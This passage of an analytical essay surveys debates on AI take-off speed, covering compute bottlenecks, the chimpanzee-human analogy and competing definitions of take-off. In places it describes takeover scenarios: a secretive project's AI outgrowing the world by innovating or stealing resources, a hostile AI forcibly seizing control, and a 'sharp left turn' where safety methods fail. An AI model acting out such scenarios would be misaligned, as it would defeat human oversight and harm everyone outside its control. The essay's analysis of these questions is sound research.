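Bottlenecks could stop the process much earlier, because the slowest steps limit the speed of the whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI research by separating two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency supplies more labour for the tasks AI can already do, much as population growth does, but the remaining tasks eventually limit progress. Greater capability increases the share of tasks AI can do. An explosion therefore also needs capability to keep rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise found that bottlenecks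 do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

### Whether experiments need too much computing power

Even an AI that could do every research task would need computing power to test its ideas. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays the same, which limits how many experiments they can run. More careful thought might make up for this, because researchers could choose better experiments and run them on smaller models, or it might be of little use without large experiments.

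Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and growth explodes when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth then explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

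Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the more a company responds by using computing power in place of staff, the higher σ must be. The estimate was 2.58, which favours an explosion. But frontier models were also growing, so a test at the same scale as the best model needed more and more computing power. When they counted how many of these tests a company could afford, instead of its total computing power, σ came out at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

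The second estimate is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That fixes the number of frontier-scale tests in advance, which they acknowledge could make the result badly wrong. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation they were estimating. The higher estimate uses somewhat better data, but it ignores the growth of frontier models, which is the main reason to expect a bottleneck.

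Even if σ is below 1, progress could speed up a lot before it reached the ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. If computing power and labour have equal weight in the formula, the exact limit is 2⁵, or 32. The speed-up would fade as ideas got harder to find, so this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

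Studies of past advances provide another reason to expect a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and test, so researchers could not simply discover them in small models and scale them up. MIT FutureTech, a research group on trends in computing, found that some innovations improve efficiency only a little in small models but a great deal in large ones. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, such innovations account for 91% of total efficiency gains when extrapolated to the largest models of 2025. The post concludes that a software-only explosion is unlikely, or would at least be quite slow.

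That inference goes too far. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing could no longer discover innovations that help only at a larger scale, but it could still look for those that help at its current scale. Nobody knows how many of these remain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding could support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely. Allowing for innovations that depend on scale makes it less likely, and the net effect is unclear.

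More analysis of the same historical data probably won't resolve this, because computing power, staff and software all grew together. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments instead. An AI company could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare how much each improves the same software. If a team with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, the bottleneck would look much less serious.

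## Whether the rise of humans is evidence for a sudden AI transition

Data on AI research cover only a few decades, too little to show whether the research would accelerate once AI automated it. Human evolution provides a much longer record and is the only process known to have produced minds capable of research. Some writers infer from the gap between humans and chimpanzees that a small improvement in a mind can suddenly make it far more powerful. Others answer that human power came from knowledge that people built up over hundreds of thousands of years.

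### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large. They have no extra part for engineering that would explain why humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps, yet a vast gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards. They conclude that intelligence has at least one threshold beyond which a little more of the same has a much larger effect, and that AI probably has thresholds too.

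Brain size may have been the smaller part of the change. In his 2013 paper on returns to intelligence, Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if our ancestors had only needed brains four times as large, the change should have taken much less than five million years.

Yudkowsky also uses the brain's energy consumption to argue that extra thinking remained useful as our ancestors evolved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and put the energy to other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He sees no sign that each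 improvement took ten times as long as the one before. He argues that if unplanned mutations could produce such gains, an AI that used each gain to improve its own design should progress faster and faster.

The skull evidence only partly supports this, because brains grew in bursts and have shrunk over the last 10,000 years. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the shrinkage could mean that the benefits of a larger brain eventually declined, and he accepts that they may have levelled off in recent evolution. The argument also lacks a figure for how much ability each increase in size or efficiency added.

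The growth of language models is a rough test of the idea that size is enough. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in GPT-2 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That thousandfold increase equals about five successive fourfold increases. The models became much more useful, but no jump resembled the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Parameters are not neurons, and a threshold may lie at a larger size, so this is evidence only against the simplest version of the argument.

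A more careful version of the argument is about how technology relates to its effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate transcript, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. An AI system could likewise contain nearly all the ideas behind a later one and have very little of its effect. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, which added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

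### Fast for evolution, slow for people

A fourfold increase in brain size over five million years is one doubling every 2.5 million years. That is about six times as fast as the largest nervous systems had grown since the Cambrian explosion, by Moravec's estimate. But the rise of humans was extremely slow by the standards of human history. People relied on cumulative culture for about 600,000 years before anyone farmed.

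Applying this to AI requires choosing a timescale. Modern humans have existed for about 0.05% of the time since the Cambrian explosion, and the same share of AI research's roughly seventy years is about two weeks. But if AI had to build up its abilities at the pace of human culture, the equivalent stage would take 300,000 years. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because we can't tell from the fossil record which AI process corresponds to natural selection and which to culture.

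It would be easier to judge whether the rise of humans is evidence for a sudden AI transition if we knew how much of the gap between humans and other animals came from brains and how much from culture. A small change in brain design might have an equivalent that programmers could make in an afternoon, whereas an AI would need time to build up a large body of knowledge. But the two causes are hard to separate. Henrich argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that genes and culture have driven human evolution together for over a million years.

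Comparing humans with chimpanzees also makes the change look more abrupt than it was. Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and the species that came between our common ancestor and us are all extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals had survived, we could compare ourselves with toolmakers at several levels of ability between chimpanzees and us.

### What natural selection favoured

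In 2018, Paul Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument by saying that natural selection had not been favouring the abilities that later set humans apart. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes this reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument".

A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on inventing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that natural selection never produced might therefore make chimpanzees much better at these things. Christiano gives two reasons why such changes might not have evolved. Natural selection doesn't favor a skill because it will benefit distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even when their group gains a great deal. Once natural selection began to favor these skills, they could improve very quickly.

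A long-distance runner who takes up rowing may improve in the same way. The runner's rowing times fall sharply at first because years of running have already strengthened their heart and lungs. Someone who had seen only the rowing times would think the runner had suddenly become much fitter.

AI developers, by contrast, have always tried to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase smoothly. On this view, AI would become valuable well before it matched people at everything. Christiano has said that a brain only as smart as a crow's might conceivably outdo humans at science if someone had designed it for that purpose.

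Yudkowsky answers that natural selection never favoured nuclear engineering in humans either. It favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear plant. He argues that natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so there must be fairly small changes to an ape's brain that make it more capable in many fields at once. AI researchers might come across a similar change. Yudkowsky grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he thinks Christiano only shows that evolution was different and then assumes that progress is normally smooth.

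Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump but is not evidence against one. To argue against a jump, he needs a separate claim, that technologies tend to improve smoothly when people work on them directly, and comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot show whether this is true. Yudkowsky shows that changes with very wide effects are possible, but not how likely AI developers are to find one all at once.

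### Ngo's two questions

Ngo tests Christiano's reply by asking whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Christiano's position is strongest if both answers are yes. Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, or 15% for both if they are independent. He still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off, because the questions are speculative and cover only a small part of what matters.

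Ngo considered three possible main reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% chance to Christiano's explanation, that natural selection did not directly favour culture. He gave 40% to culture not being very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills, and 15% to the necessary skills being too complex for such animals to acquire.

If culture becomes useful only once other skills are good enough, it could take off abruptly even if natural selection favours it throughout. Ngo illustrates this with copying accuracy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average for about 1/(1 − p) attempts, which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Steady improvements in copying would therefore make culture more and more valuable. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, as in Henrich's model of how populations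 lose skills. A species would probably become able to preserve them one after another, which would make the overall change smoother.

The second question is about ideas that AI researchers overlook. Ngo's example is their neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised a simple kind of network in *Perceptrons*. Discovering an idea late could have a larger effect, because computers become more powerful in the meantime. If more computing power can make up for missing ideas, its steady growth smooths out progress. But if ideas and computing power make each other more valuable, a late idea produces a bigger jump. Ngo was very uncertain, but thought the latter had become more plausible as researchers relied less on knowledge built in by hand.

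Readers of Ngo's post objected that Christiano's argument requires only that developers keep choosing systems for their usefulness, even if they miss some simple improvements. Ngo's partial answer was that developers choose the training tasks, but the training process determines the details of the network, which no one fully understands. If developers train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow, those abilities could appear as by-products, much as engineering ability did in humans.

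An AI can be valuable when it does only part of a job, because people can do the rest, whereas an animal has to do everything necessary to survive. Ngo considers this a natural reason to expect the economic usefulness of AI to grow fairly smoothly, even if researchers miss important ideas.

### Can accumulation start only once?

The forecaster Matthew Barnett argues that the decisive change in human history was going from no accumulation of culture to some. Each generation had previously started again with much the same knowledge, but after this change knowledge could grow indefinitely. An AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people do would not repeat that change. It would make the economy more productive, but it would work within human civilisation rather than create a separate one.

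Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013. One answer is that humans could be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". Humans cannot transfer a complete skill from one brain to another or make thousands of copies of Einstein, but AI systems might be able to do both.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this does not settle the matter, because the first 1% could be the most valuable. A thousand beings who pass on 1% of their thinking might outcompete a hundred million who pass on nothing, but it does not follow that a thousand who pass on everything would outcompete a hundred million who pass on 1%. He then asks why, if the first step mattered most, printing and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

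The long-run record makes this question difficult for Barnett. Stone tools improved slowly for hundreds of thousands of years after people began to accumulate knowledge, and the largest changes in output came much later, with farming and industry. Population growth explains part of that acceleration, and better ways to store, share and use knowledge probably made an enormous difference too.

Barnett's conclusion also depends on the word "slightly". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a future AI system that could run as millions of copies and absorb information at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in the prospects of such systems, and he notes that the physical world may slow them down. But an AI with even a tenth of that speed advantage would differ much more from a human researcher than the one in Barnett's example. Barnett's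 argument is therefore stronger against the claim that an AI could invent a new civilisation by itself than against the claim that AI could rapidly transform the existing one.

### Culture and the genetic bottleneck

The AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the sudden rise of humans to a peculiarity of evolution in his essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods for keeping AI safe stop working. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists Pope's argument among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares.

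In most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Its descendants inherit only genes, which change slightly in each generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. That estimate is very crude, because it treats a change in a brain and a generation of natural selection as equal units. Even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance a hundred times faster.

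On this account, individual human brains could improve smoothly without much effect until people could pass on enough knowledge. Culture then let people use a vast amount of learning that would previously have been lost.

AI developers do not waste learning on anything like this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them and adjusting the design slightly. They often train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all of a model's predecessors together used about 11% as much as it did. Reusing all of that earlier training would be useful, but it could not produce a jump like the one Pope attributes to culture.

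Pope concludes that if we understand why humans advanced so suddenly, and the cause does not apply to AI, we should stop using evolution to predict how fast AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope's logic is right, since a fully explained case is weak evidence about situations where its cause is absent, but it is unclear whether anyone has fully explained the rise of humans.

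Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argues that if getting around the genetic bottleneck were enough for a species to take off, other species should have taken off too. Many animals already pass on information without genes, for example by teaching their young or letting them imitate adults. Some monkeys have many brain cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another animal perform it, which may help them copy one another. Perhaps humans found something more specific, such as language that could express new ideas by combining symbols. Culture could then have become a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and changed much faster than genes.

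Pope replied that animals' other channels carry only a limited amount of information. They give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture lets the advantage grow from one generation to the next. This fits the evidence that animal traditions rarely build up, but it doesn't explain why only humans developed a culture that accumulates. Pope's comparison with AI training works well if humans simply passed on more information. But if they discovered a new way of organising information, AI systems might discover another one, and the change could be abrupt.

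Researchers outside the AI debate have not settled the question either. Birch and Heyes ask why only humans have fast cumulative cultural evolution. They propose that the ability itself evolved culturally, a hypothesis they consider plausible and worth further study. If they are right, people partly learned how to learn from one another, and a species could get better at this without genetic change. Holekamp and Miikkulainen doubt the broader idea that learning from others explains the evolution of general intelligence. They find it of limited use and argue that a good explanation should cover every species known to have general intelligence.

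### What AI inherits and shares

Chimpanzees had no large body of knowledge to learn from, so they gained little from becoming better at learning from each other, and without such learning the knowledge could not build up. Language models avoid this problem because developers train them on human writing, so they start with the culture that our ancestors had to create. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI as they were for humans.

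AI systems have only recently begun to add much to the stock of knowledge. The hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 are an early example. Other models can learn from such results, so AI could still repeat the part of human history in which each generation improves the next one's education. But this time the process would not start from nothing, because libraries, laboratories and billions of educated people already exist.

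Copying is also different. A company can duplicate a trained model exactly, without the mistakes and forgetting that affect human students. In Henrich's model, the typical copying loss α would fall to zero, and average skill would rise in each generation by

Δz = β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners and β measures how much their results vary. A population no longer has to reach a minimum size to keep a skill. A thousand learners gain about 7.5β per generation and a million gain about 14.4β, so a thousand times as many learners improve a little less than twice as much. Speed matters much more, because Henrich's generations last for decades, whereas one AI system can send a result to a million others within seconds.

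But exact copying reduces variation, which progress in the model depends on. Identical copies tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes. If β also fell to zero, skill would not improve at all, however many copies there were. Highly connected groups of people had a similar problem in experiments. Developers can give copies different tasks or training, but then the copies are no longer identical, and combining what they have learned becomes harder.

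Most AI systems also still lose much of what they learn while working. A language model can fail to retain a new idea from one conversation to the next. Pope describes animals before culture in a similar way, but he does so to argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that weak long-term memory and the inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that fixing them might make everything else "click".

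That is the most plausible way for AI to repeat the human transition, but the gain would probably be much smaller. Developers already let AI systems keep notes, and they train later models partly on earlier models' work, so some of what the systems learn is already preserved. Better memory would also have to improve on models already trained on much of what people have written, whereas human culture began with no comparable store of knowledge to improve on.

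The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence that a somewhat larger model will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. It does show that modest changes in a mind can have very large effects once several abilities work together. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no one knows which abilities mattered most in humans, so no one can use the comparison to estimate how close AI is to a similar threshold or how likely it is to reach one.

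A sudden transition could also have causes that human evolution lacked. Pope rejects the comparison with human evolution, but thinks AI progress could accelerate sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. He also describes the possibility of an AI that runs its own experiments to collect training data, for instance in biology, much faster than human scientists could. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, since neither would suddenly make use of so much learning that had previously been wasted, and researchers could study early versions of both. A less abrupt transition could still be fast. Ngo points out that even Christiano's continuous take-off would happen much faster than any mainstream view expects.

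## Take-off defined by elapsed time and by who pulls ahead

A smooth take-off can still be fast, so anyone who forecasts its speed has to say what they are timing. The simplest definitions count the time between a chosen starting point and end point. Another approach classifies take-offs by whether one AI project outgrows everyone else or the whole economy speeds up together. People use "slow" and "fast" for both, which has led to many arguments between people who were discussing different things.

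### From human level to superintelligence

Nick Bostrom measures take-off from the point when an AI system roughly matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a rich country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined abilities of all humanity. Both thresholds are fixed at roughly 2014 levels, so they don't rise if people become more capable. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, which leaves a take-off of three weeks unclassified.

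The categories reflect what people would have time to do. In a slow take-off, governments could train experts, test policies and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but would struggle to build new ones. In a fast one, almost everything would depend on preparations they had already made.

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

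Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises linearly. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance also halves each time intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic, with r = 2. But if recalcitrance doubles each time, it cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence rises linearly again.

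Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off likely, because AI near human level would attract more investment and then start to improve itself, while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might fall. He imagines a system with two parts, one that uses specialised tricks and one that reasons generally. As long as the general part gives worse answers, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system improves as fast as the general part does, even if the effort spent on it stays the same.

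The ratio cannot be used to make predictions without a separate estimate of recalcitrance. The reading-group guide notes that the ratio is true by definition, and that the obvious way to find a system's recalcitrance is to compare past effort with past progress. The guide also questions whether an AI project would reach the crossover soon after human level. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. This kind of feedback doesn't matter much until a project produces most of what it uses.

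Bostrom also suggested that a human-level AI might quickly become much more capable by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the guide objected that developers would already have used that advantage before AI reached human level. Developers largely did so, training language models on much of the web while the models were still far worse than people at most tasks.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

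Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a draft from early 2023, starts the clock earlier. Its main measure starts when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could take over 100%. Three details make this more exact than it sounds:

- Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020, so a task that earned them $2 trillion counts twice as much as one that earned them $1 trillion.
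- "Readily" means that adapting the AI and the workplace would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority.
- There must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. An AI that could do half of all tasks would not meet the standard if the world had only enough chips to run one copy.

The period Davidson measures therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so a forecast of three years for one does not contradict a forecast of three months for the other. Davidson guessed that the next stage, from AI that matches professionals at nearly everything to AI that greatly surpasses them, would take less than a year.

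His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduce the forecast to dividing the difficulty gap by the growth rate of "effective compute". Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and the difficulty gap is how much more of it is needed to train the 100% AI than the 20% AI. In the middle case, the gap is about 3,000-fold and effective compute grows 20-fold a year, so take-off lasts about three years. It lasts six months if the gap is tenfold and growth is 100-fold a year, and sixteen years if the gap is 100-million-fold and growth is threefold a year.

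The size of the gap is harder to estimate. The comparison with chimpanzee brains suggests that a modest increase in scale could be enough to close it. But some tasks may be far easier for AI than others, so it could automate a fifth of the economy long before it could automate the rest.

Davidson also gave two sets of probabilities, one for the whole economy and one for AI research alone. For both, he assumed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would arrive by 2100. He warned that the probabilities were not robust.

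| Length of take-off | Chance, counting from 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy | Chance, counting from 20% to 100% of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Both columns describe the same expected future. Davidson expected AI to take over AI research sooner than other work, so by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding it up. Measuring from the point when AI does a fifth of AI research gives a longer take-off, because it includes the slower years before AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks.

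The forecast also depended on how much computing power the final AI would need. When Davidson lowered the middle estimate of this requirement 100,000-fold, the chance of a take-off lasting under a year, measured across the whole economy, rose from 25% to 40%.

The 20% threshold can be criticised as arbitrary. Davidson's slides avoid this problem by counting backwards from full automation. In the median simulation, the doubling time for the quality of AI software falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years two years before it, and to two to three months in the final year. This shows the acceleration without a starting threshold, although someone must still recognise when full automation has arrived. Davidson also acknowledged that nobody can measure the percentage of tasks directly. AI may already have passed 20% without anyone being able to prove it, because the measure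 depends on what organisations could achieve after a year of adjustments they may never make.

### What AI can do and what it changes

Davidson's percentages describe capability take-off, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level. Impact take-off is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. For the economy, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests measuring the time from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to when it causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example by raising the growth rate about tenfold.

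AI's impact can lag behind its capability. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but expected people to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. Companies take time to adopt new technology, workers may resist it, and people would be reluctant to hand over important decisions even to an AI they had good reason to trust. Physical equipment also limits impact. In Davidson's growth model, infinite mental work would raise output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stayed the same.

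But impact can also grow faster than capability, if companies adopt AI more quickly as it becomes more advanced. In the extreme case, regulations keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a hostile AI forcibly takes control. The gap between capability and impact is probably smallest in AI research, since AI companies can use their own systems with few outside restrictions.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive economic growth each month and has found no decisive evidence of take-off. This is useful evidence about impact but weak evidence about capability. The hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 could reflect a very large advance in capability and still barely affect that year's economic figures.

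### One project or the whole economy

None of these measures depends on who controls the AI, a central issue in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in *The Weak Inside View* and the posts that followed it. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump, without warning, from almost no power to overwhelming power. He put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

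*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of this "local" explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a powerful new design for its AI. The discovery leads to others, which the team keeps secret. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing resources, and within days to months it is more powerful than everyone else together.

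Whether one project pulls ahead depends on how much faster it grows than its rivals. A project with a millionth of the world's capacity has to double about 20 more times than the rest of the world to catch up. If it doubles every week while everyone else doubles every 20 years, it needs about 20 weeks. If everyone else doubles every month, it needs about 26 weeks. If everyone else also doubles every week, it never catches up, even though the world is changing very fast.

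Hanson expected something like the last case. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* puts him under "slow" take-off, but Hanson's view was "slow" only in that he denied a single project would leave the others behind. Barnett notes that Hanson thought AI could make world output double within months. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's estimate that the economy would next double about once a month, because Hanson hadn't specified which invention would cause the change. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. But he saw no reason for an AI that rewrote itself and thought millions of times faster than people to be limited to one doubling a month. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all possible inventions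 together, and that he was unsure which would produce which growth rate.

Yudkowsky's argument relied on an AI being able to redesign itself, which people have never done with their brains. He made the same point about evolution, since the cats that natural selection produced did not improve natural selection. An AI that improved the process of improvement would therefore be unlike anything since life began.

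Hanson tried to test this against history. If improvements to the improving process matter most, the largest rises in growth should have come from inventions such as writing and scientific thinking. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of how quickly a process finds better designs. If a new kind of wolf hunted 20% better but used 10% more energy, a fixed supply of prey might support fewer wolves. This is a fair objection to measuring intelligence by population or output, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory without the historical test Hanson wanted.

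Even if Yudkowsky is right about speed, one project would not necessarily win. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky's theory, as stated, implied nothing about how unequal the transition would be. Yudkowsky's clearest historical example of a takeover is the first molecule that copied itself, which had no competitors because nothing else on Earth was evolving. An AI project would start among other AI projects, all able to buy similar tools and learn from published work.

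Hanson also doubted that there is a single great discovery to make. He argued that the overall design of an AI system had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, and that minds, like cities, owe most of their abilities to many well-made details. He compared the local explosion to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" and using it to rule the town. The comparison is weaker if one discovery lets an AI produce the details itself, which is what Yudkowsky expected.

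### AI's share of the economy

In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann measures take-off by how long autonomous AI systems take to go from carrying out, say, 10% of world economic activity to 90%. This measure works whether AI is one system or millions. Ordinary software doesn't count, because the AI has to make its own decisions.

Baumann also suggests comparing the time AI's share of output takes to rise from 10% to 50% with the time it takes to rise from 50% to 90%. Each stage requires AI's output to grow ninefold relative to everyone else's. If AI's output doubles every year and everyone else's stays constant, each stage takes about 3.2 years. A shorter second stage would mean that AI's relative growth was speeding up.

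Take-off time can be measured by economic or political change as well as by the clock. Economic time is how long the same growth in output would take at today's pace, at which the world economy doubles about every 20 years. A six-month take-off in which output doubled every month would last 120 years in economic time. Political time applies the same method to changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values, so ten years of it means ten times as much change as an average year brings now. Baumann thinks a take-off could plausibly be quick by the clock but much slower by these other measures. Clock time still matters for anything that does not speed up with the economy, such as raising children or passing a law.

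| What the definition follows | Start | End | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's human level to superintelligence | AI matches a typical adult | AI far surpasses all of humanity combined | Clock time, from minutes to centuries |
| Davidson's share of tasks | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Years |
| Economic impact | AI adds about $5 trillion a year to output | Growth is about ten times as fast | Years |
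| Local explosion | One team's AI has a tiny share of world resources | It is more powerful than the rest of the world | Days to months |
| AI's share of the economy | Autonomous AI does 10% of economic activity | It does 90% | Clock, economic or political time |

Christiano's definition uses the growth of world output alone, with no milestone for AI.

### Two hard cases

An AI might prove theorems that no mathematician can prove and still be unable to run a small shop. If it passed human level in mathematics years ago and needs another ten years to pass it in shopkeeping, "human-level" has no single date. If Bostrom's measure of take-off starts only when the AI has no weaknesses left, the AI will by then be far better than people at almost everything else. Baumann concludes that human-level AI would mark the end of the transition rather than its beginning. The remaining step to superintelligence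 might take only weeks, and people could call the take-off fast even though they had lived through a decade of upheaval.

Davidson's measure deals with this better, because it allows for a system that can do some tasks and not others. But mathematicians earn a tiny fraction of the world's wages, so an AI that surpassed all of them would hardly move the percentage, even if its discoveries greatly sped up AI research. The share of the economy would not rise either until someone used the AI for paid work.

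The rise of humans is just as hard to date. Its starting point could be when our ancestors came to rely on cumulative culture about 600,000 years ago, when the first modern humans appeared 300,000 years ago, when farming began about 12,000 years ago, or when industry began about 250 years ago. The take-off is more than 2,000 times as long if measured from the earliest of these dates rather than the latest.

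Economic time counts each doubling of world output as 20 years. By Roodman's figures, output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. Those 12,000 years therefore come to only about 310 years of economic time, and the doubling between 2000 and 2019 counts as much as one that took a thousand years.

Bostrom notes that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the age that ended shortly before farming began. He suggests that, by the fixed standard of that time, humanity as a whole may be approaching superintelligence. If so, a very slow take-off is nearly complete, which supports the view that the intelligence explosion began long before AI. However, this take-off would have occurred in the population as a whole, while individual brains changed little.

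Who pulled ahead depends on which groups are compared. Humans left every other species far behind, but farming and industry spread among many societies, and no single band of hunters outgrew the rest of humanity. Likewise, AI could overtake people as a whole without any one model or company overtaking the others.

### Why "slow" misleads

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that newcomers naturally take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Many people who use the word mean only that progress will be smooth. Smooth progress could bring powerful AI sooner, because weaker systems would already be helping to build the next ones, whereas in a sudden take-off AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. The *Takeoff speeds report* likewise argues that, for a given difficulty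 of building the final AI, a faster take-off means a longer wait for it.

Christiano made a similar claim, that a slow take-off means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow take-off usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today.

Whether a slower take-off brings AI's effects earlier or later depends on which date is held fixed. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way. AI can then do a fifth of all tasks by 2030 if take-off lasts ten years, but not until 2039 if it lasts one year, so the slower take-off brings large effects earlier. If instead AI can do a fifth of all tasks in 2030 either way, the slower take-off delays superintelligence from 2031 to 2040. Christiano's claim fits the first comparison, while a reader who takes "slow" to mean "later" has the second in mind.

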